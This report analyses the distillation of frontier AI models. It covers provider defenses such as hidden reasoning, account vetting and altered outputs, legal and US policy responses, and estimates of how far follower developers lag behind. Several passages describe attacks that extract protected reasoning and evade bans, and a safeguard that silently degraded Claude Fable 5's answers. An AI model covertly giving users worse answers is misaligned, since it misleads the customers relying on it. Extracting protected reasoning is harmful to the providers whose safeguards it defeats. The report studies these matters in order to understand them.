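That figure covers only reasoning tokens, according to Anthropic's statement in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so a distiller can still collect ordinary answers. It also excludes any extraction Anthropic fails to notice. And when a student model is trained on less data, its gains shrink much more slowly than the data does, as the model that learned from only 920 of R1's traces illustrates.

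### Hiding the reasoning

Providers hide reasoning traces because student models learn so much from them. Anthropic tested this with traces from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's post. The share of the gain that summaries preserve depends on the student's score before training. It is more than half if that score was 60%, but less than a fifth if it was 70%.

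In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with easier problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from three commercial models. Their introduction describes this reasoning as summaries.

| Training data | GSM8K (grade-school math) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and bare answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
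| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, the student model scored about 50 points higher when trained on Gemini's summarized reasoning than when trained on bare answers. The same student reached 57% with full traces from a small open-weight teacher. Summaries therefore seem to lose little on easy problems, although the two results come from different teachers. On MATH, the student scored less than a point higher with Gemini's reasoning than with bare answers.

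Hidden reasoning can also leak. Claude's API returns it in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so Claude can continue its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes people extracting protected reasoning from its models, from July 2026 or earlier, without breaking any encryption.

Both companies have since tightened their rules. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether a block comes back with the same messages, instructions and tools that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to have the reasoning discarded. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

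OpenAI discards reasoning in similar cases. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Such tests cover only the attacks OpenAI thought to try.

Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Many agents shorten a long conversation by replacing its early part with a summary, and software that does this may now need rewriting. A customer can let the API discard the reasoning instead, but the model may then write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. More seriously, O'Shei objects that an agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it's going wrong, so a customer who can't read it may notice only after the agent has done some damage.

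### Identifying the copiers

A provider can also try to refuse distillers as customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and by February it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Students and small companies therefore face more checks because of other people's fraud. The checks also have limits. Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the three campaigns it disclosed that month, and Just Security notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

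A developer can rarely identify a distiller from a single prompt. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might do. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. However, a startup that runs agents all day could show similar usage patterns.

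Anthropic says that its classifier for extraction attempts has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a person chatting with Claude would rarely be blocked by mistake, but an agent may send hundreds of requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the errors were independent, a task with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors probably cluster, so most customers would see none and a few would see many. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

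Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began, and has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a trillion tokens with a typical agent's mix of input and output would cost about $10 million. Anthropic can afford to lose this revenue, but a smaller provider might find it harder to turn such customers away.

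Distillers who lose access to Claude can move to a model with weaker protection, so Anthropic has urged other providers to adopt similar defenses. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information about distillation. The agencies want cloud platforms and API resellers to take part too, because distillers spread their requests across all of them.

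### Altering the answers

The agencies also recommend "subtly" altering responses to suspected distillers, so that the text is worth less as training data. *The Distillation Game* includes the most careful test of this idea. Its own defense, Product-of-Experts (PoE), runs a small model alongside the teacher as a stand-in for the copier's student. The provider then combines the two models' probabilities for each token:

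released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (small model's probability)^γ

Suppose the teacher gives one next step a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, while the small model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With γ at 0.65, the released model chooses the first step only 28% of the time. The defense suppresses steps that the teacher would take and a weak model wouldn't, because a student has the most to learn from them, but those may also be the steps that customers are paying for.

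Allouah and colleagues compared PoE with antidistillation sampling (ADS), an earlier method that estimates how much each token would help a student improve. The teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and the student was again the small Llama model. They trained it both as a passive student, which gives all the released text equal weight, and as an adaptive student, which gives more weight to the examples that seem most useful.

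| Test and defense | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, ADS lowers the teacher's accuracy by 5 points and a passive student's by 23. Against an adaptive student, it lowers both by about 5 points, so honest customers lose as much accuracy as the copier does and wait almost three times as long for their answers. PoE does slightly better and is cheaper to run. Allouah and colleagues regard even these results as optimistic, because a real distiller could do more than reweight the text it already has. The models were also small and the tasks were all mathematics, so the results may not apply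 to a frontier model that writes software.

Altered text can be hard to read as well. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk about ADS, the speaker describes mostly reasonable traces that contained scraps of computer code in the middle of a school math problem. A third method rewrites the traces after they are generated. It cut a student's score on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% without hurting the teacher's performance, but it did so mostly by removing the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that the median trace in the published data had shrunk from 240 words to 2.

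A provider could spare most customers by altering only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. But it will sometimes suspect the wrong people, and if it alters their answers secretly, they won't know the answers are worse. Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Fable 5 openly passed suspected distillation requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but the launch post didn't mention a separate safeguard against helping to develop frontier language models. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that this hidden safeguard could degrade answers without notice, and describes distillation as its target, though Anthropic's statement refers to "frontier LLM development". Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong trade-off" and said it would make the safeguard visible.

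Secrecy may not work for long. The agencies report that Chinese companies already test the quality of the text they collect to detect such countermeasures.

### Keeping the best models back

Developers can also withhold a model or offer it only to selected customers. This protects its outputs better than any filter can, but honest customers who aren't selected can't use the model at all.

Withholding a model from general release doesn't necessarily prevent others from matching its skills. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Five months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits at a comparable level, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026). Zhipu is unlikely to have trained on much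 of Mythos Preview's output. But Anthropic says Zhipu distilled cyber skills from leading American models, and the ones on general sale may have been capable enough for that purpose.

### Who owns a model's output?

For now, leading developers mostly rely on contracts. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treated the Chinese campaigns as breaches of their terms of service. A provider can close an account for such a breach, but suing is harder when the customer on record is a fake identity run by a proxy service.

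Property law might give the companies a stronger claim, but nobody knows yet whether it applies. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee examines copyright, trade secrets and contract, and argues that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access and what limits applied to it. A model's ordinary answers seem unlikely to qualify as trade secrets, since the provider sells them to almost anyone. Its hidden reasoning is a better candidate because the provider works to keep it secret. Even with a good legal theory, American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China, as Just Security points out.

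A law against all distillation would prohibit much normal business. OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models, according to CNAS. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says using closed APIs for distillation has long been a gray area, and it lists Olmo among the models distilled partly from closed ones. To avoid banning these practices, lawmakers would have to target fraud and evasion rather than the training method.

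### What has the US government done?

So far the US government has mainly issued warnings. In the White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defenses, according to Axios. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Trump officials threatened sanctions in July. The September advisory made recommendations to companies but didn't punish anyone.

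The most discussed penalty is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organizations that need a license to receive American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the department had not listed any company for distillation. David Sacks had suggested that leading developers' own defenses could make government action less urgent. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still called for Entity List sanctions and for Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill against the theft of AI models. Five days later, the House committees' report included recommendations for penalizing "illicit extraction".

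Two other proposals would restrict government use of Chinese models. H.R. 10670, introduced on October 1, would ban federal agencies from using them or software built on them. The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers and models substantially derived from those models, including by distillation. Neither was law as of mid-October. The defense bill could also affect American companies such as Cursor, whose Composer 2 is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

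Putting a company on the Entity List may not stop it from distilling. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025 over its alleged help to the Chinese military, but the agencies say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Just Security's plan therefore adds limits on cloud computing, sanctions on the researchers and proxy services involved, and finally a freeze on dealings with the companies themselves. Just Security concedes that blacklisted Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

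### What would a successful cut-off change?

Beren Millidge of Zyphra expects little to change. Millidge points out that American developers buy much of their training data from companies that pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts too, and Millidge thinks its developers distill mainly because it's cheaper and easier. They could also use rejection sampling on their own models, which works but uses more compute.

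Experts cost far more than a teacher model, though. A 6,000-token solution costs 24 cents at Fable 5.2's prices, while an expert who spent an hour on it, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost about 400 times as much. A hundred thousand expert solutions would cost $10 million, which a company of MiniMax's size could afford. Ten billion tokens of them would cost about $167 million, more than MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Experts could therefore replace a teacher model for the hardest problems but not for bulk text.

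Open-weight models could supply the bulk text, and they are often better teachers. But if many of them got some of their skill from closed models, as the agencies claim, cutting off access to those models would gradually weaken this source too.

Anthropic argues that cutting off access and restricting chips reinforce each other, because distillation at scale also needs advanced chips. In July it called for tighter export controls and cited distillation as a reason (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The argument is only partly right, because buying text and running SFT on it take few chips compared with pretraining and reinforcement learning. Export controls therefore do little to limit how much text a follower can collect, but they do limit what the follower can build with that text.

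Reuters notes that distillation could in turn undercut the controls. If distillation has narrowed a tenfold gap in compute to 3.3-fold, ending it would restore the full gap, which is the same effect as taking away two-thirds of the follower's chips. If the follower found substitutes for distillation that still halved the compute it needed, the gap would be only fivefold. Halving the follower's chips would double the gap in each of these cases.

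Lambert thinks limiting chips would matter more than limiting access to models. The growing role of reinforcement learning supports this, because a follower can find other models to distill but still needs chips for reinforcement learning. American policy has not consistently tightened chip limits. In January 2026, the Trump administration relaxed its review of exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

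The new defenses will help settle the argument, but not immediately, because followers can keep training on text they have already collected. If access matters a great deal, Chinese models should start to fall behind in coding and agentic work, the skills distillers wanted most, but if Millidge is right, their progress should hardly change.

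## Does learning from the leader keep a follower behind for good?

A follower can't train on a model's answers before the model exists, so learning from a leader always involves some delay. How long the delay is and whether it lasts depend mainly on how much more computing power the leader has.

### A simple model of the lag

A developer's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. It grows when the developer gets more chips and when it finds better ways to use them. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower and both know the same general methods. The follower also has a saving factor of s, because it can learn from the leader's models. If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and ability depends only on effective compute, then:

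lag in years = log(R ÷ s) ÷ log(g)

If compute grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no saving is 12 months behind. A fourfold saving in compute, in line with Epoch AI's "several-fold" guess for distillation, cuts the lag to about 5 months.

The real growth rate of effective compute is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) put the yearly improvement in methods at roughly three- to fourfold. With fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold improvement in methods, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so training runs may not be able to keep growing this fast. If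 training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Tenfold gap, no saving | Tenfold gap, fourfold saving | Twentyfold gap, fourfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold | 13.7 months | 5.5 months | 9.6 months |
| 10-fold | 12.0 months | 4.8 months | 8.4 months |
| 15-fold | 10.2 months | 4.1 months | 7.1 months |

Faster growth by the leader shortens the follower's lag in time, because the leader passed the follower's current level more recently. It doesn't bring the follower closer to the leader in ability.

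If the gap in computing power stays the same, the lag also stays the same, however fast both sides grow. At fifteenfold growth a year, each doubling of the gap adds about three months. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's only threefold, a tenfold gap would become 28-fold in two years. With a fourfold saving in compute, the lag would grow from 4.1 to 8.6 months over those two years.

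*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate of how fast methods improve. It tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach a given benchmark score, which fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the results. Some of that fall probably comes from distillation and fast-following, so using this estimate for g in the formula would count the follower's savings twice. A critic of the analysis said that newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to answering. The critic still agreed that a threefold yearly saving is too low for a developer that is catching up.

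### Waiting for the teacher

The formula assumes that the follower can use its teacher immediately. In fact it has to wait until the leader releases the model, and then it has to train its own. This sets a minimum:

lag ≥ wait for the teacher's release + follower's training time

The follower's computing power keeps growing while it waits and trains, so the two delays overlap. The lag is roughly the longer of the two rather than their sum.

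A follower can wait months before it has access to a leader's new capabilities. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Ordinary customers could not use a model of similar ability until Fable 5 came out on June 9, 15 weeks later. If a follower then needed three months to train, as Epoch AI supposes, it would be about six and a half months behind Anthropic's staff. Outsiders usually count from the public release, so they would see a lag of only three months.

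A follower can train a model in less time by repeating only the later stages. In its model description, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training.

Because of this minimum, increasing the saving factor eventually stops helping. With a tenfold gap, fifteenfold growth and three months of training, the follower gains nothing from a saving above about fivefold. At that point it already has enough computing power and is only waiting for the teacher model to become available and for its own training run to finish.

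### Why the lag might last

A follower that only imitates must repeat this wait for every new model. The leader can lengthen the wait by holding back its best models. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing this because they were unsure which models they could legally release.

Leaders can also use AI to speed up their own research, and with more chips they can run more copies of their best models. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains so far to be perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected larger gains within a few years. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports some signs of this. People working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is evidence of faster programming, which is only one part of research.

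If AI help raised the yearly improvement in the leader's methods from threefold to sixfold, and none of the extra improvement reached the follower, the lag would grow by about two and a half months every year. In practice, followers can also pay to use the leaders' models for research, though they can afford fewer copies and can't use the models the leaders withhold. More copies may also bring diminishing gains. In a report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they divide up their work and combine the results.

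Leaders also have more users to learn from. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer doesn't see how they use it.

Even when everyone can use a better method, it helps the leaders first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the benefit into two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money, including the one already ahead.

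Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers, with large, medium and small budgets, that all want some new ability. After one improvement in efficiency, only the largest can afford it. After a second, the medium-sized developer can too, and after a third, so can the smallest. By then the largest has much more advanced abilities. This example assumes that budgets stay the same and everyone has access to the same methods. In reality, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret, which increases their lead.

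Developers with larger training runs may also get more out of the same method. An earlier estimate was that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement in small training runs. In their summary, they attribute most of the total to methods that save more as training runs get larger.

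Pilz and colleagues see an important exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders can no longer gain much from better methods and followers can catch up. Something similar may happen with routine office work. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open-source models to eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries. A better model would hardly matter for those queries. But in trading or law, where customers compete with each other, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot.

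### A copied model still needs chips to run

Even if a follower matched the leader's best model, it would have fewer chips to run it on. With a tenth of the chips and a model that needs the same compute per answer, it could serve a tenth as many users or run a tenth as many agents. It would also earn less to spend on new chips and have less capacity for experiments and reinforcement learning.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make as many units. The article estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, and predicted that this would matter more to the economy than a small gap between the best models. More recent figures in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) suggest a smaller but still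 very large difference, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China.

China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Huawei's leading chip was about a third as fast as Nvidia's. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of its main AI chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Fewer than half the chips from Huawei's manufacturer reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless export controls weakened or China solved several hard technical problems unusually quickly. Individual companies can still reduce their shortage by renting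 computing power abroad.

### How could a follower get past the leader?

A student model can overtake the stronger model it learns from. The clearest commercial example is Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger Claude Opus that had helped to train it. Interconnects uses this example to dispute the claim that Chinese developers could never pass the American frontier if they distill, though it considers that outcome unlikely and dependent on when each side releases its models. Conditions were also favorable for Sonnet, because Anthropic owned both models and had full access to the teacher and plenty of computing power.

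A follower can also combine the strengths of several teachers. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest score yet in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it in software engineering. A follower could learn mathematics from Astra and programming from Fable. OpenAI and Anthropic can't learn from each other's models this way without breaking each other's terms, so a follower that ignores those terms has a wider choice of teachers.

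After learning from its teacher models, a follower can improve further through its own reinforcement learning. For example, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as sharing Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits. Zhipu says this ability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests. Distillation from other American models may also have helped.

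Catching up also makes it easier to overtake. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need an idea that made its training ten times as efficient to draw level. If learning from the leader cut the compute it needed to a quarter, an idea that made training 2.5 times as efficient would be enough, as long as the leader didn't have it too. A follower's lead might not last long, though. Several developers reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within about four months, and a leader with more chips could probably copy a follower's idea at least as fast.

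Followers have already passed some of the leading developers on particular tests. Moonshot's K3 came first in a ranking of models for web page design, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. Willison reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. So a follower can pass some of the models it might have learned from and still trail the best one.

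### How far behind are followers now?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than followers with leaders. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers. But not all open-weight developers are short of computing power, and some followers keep their best models closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open-weight model with the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high on a version of Artificial Analysis's tests designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies,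 so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the main reason for its lag.

Other measurements give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months for slightly older open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

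Private tests are especially useful because developers can't train on their questions. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another unusual test, in which models answer questions about photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

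The table's last column gives the saving factor that would produce each lag if the leader had ten times the follower's compute and the frontier's effective compute grew fifteenfold a year.

| Test | Lag in months | Saving factor that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index (Epoch AI) | 4 | 4.1 |
| Length of agents' tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 | 3.7 |
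| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 | 2.6–4.1 |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4–7 | 2.1–4.1 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 | 2.1–2.6 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 7 | 2.1 |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 | 1.0–1.6 |

On the private benchmarks, followers are about as far behind as they would be with no savings. Some of their apparent success on public tests may come from training for those tests. But the private tests may cover different skills, and the comparison rests on about 110 results, so the difference between public and private tests is less certain than the ranges suggest.

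A follower may also take longer to reach the leader's current level than the leader took to cover the same distance. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models were about 8 points behind in early 2026. The frontier has gained an average of 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, a follower would need about seven months to gain 8 points, compared with the four months the leader took. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, although K3 was only about five months behind on the usual measure.

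That projection may be too pessimistic. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1 in Raschka's comparison, and Epoch AI rates Fable 5.1 higher than scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. But the two comparisons use different tests, and Chinese models tend to do better on Artificial Analysis's tests.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. But Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both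 rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but a single strong release can change such trends substantially.

The best closed model was ahead in every one of these measurements. That fits a lasting lag better than it fits followers generally overtaking leaders, but it cannot prove that followers will stay behind forever. The lag is short enough that a follower with one very good idea, or a well-timed release, could briefly take the lead.

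### Why a steady lag doesn't reveal distillation's share

Even an exact measurement of the lag would give only the ratio of the compute gap to the saving factor. At fifteenfold annual growth, a four-month lag means the gap is about 2.5 times the saving. The leader could have ten times the follower's compute if the follower has a fourfold saving, five times if the saving is twofold, or only 2.5 times if there is no saving.

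Outsiders can't easily tell which of these possibilities is right. Smuggled and rented chips make Chinese developers' computing power hard to estimate. The saving factor also includes everything else that helps the follower more than the leader, such as efficient engineering and copied methods. Training for the benchmarks would also look like a saving. If the follower is mostly waiting for teacher models and training runs, distillation could save it a lot of compute without shortening the lag further.

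Epoch AI thinks the time lag has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too. In February 2026, Interconnects doubted that the lag would be an easy way to measure distillation's contribution.

Comparing skills might be more informative. If distillation mattered a great deal, followers should be closest in the skills they copy most, such as programming, and furthest behind in those where the leaders' models refuse to answer. The longer lag in cybersecurity fits this prediction, but followers may simply have put less work into security. GLM-5.3's rapid progress after more post-training suggests that less work explains at least part of the lag.

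### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI concludes that a follower probably can't catch up with the leader, even by combining distillation, copied methods and its own inventions, though Epoch doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Even a tenfold saving in compute would leave the follower a training run behind in anything it had to learn from a newly released teacher model.

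The gap could change, however. Epoch AI thinks export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production will probably keep it from narrowing much in the next two or three years, and that it may well widen. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. Epoch AI is much less certain about the longer term, since China could catch up in making chips. A follower with as many chips as the leader could develop its own methods at the same scale, and would no longer have to wait to learn from the leader.
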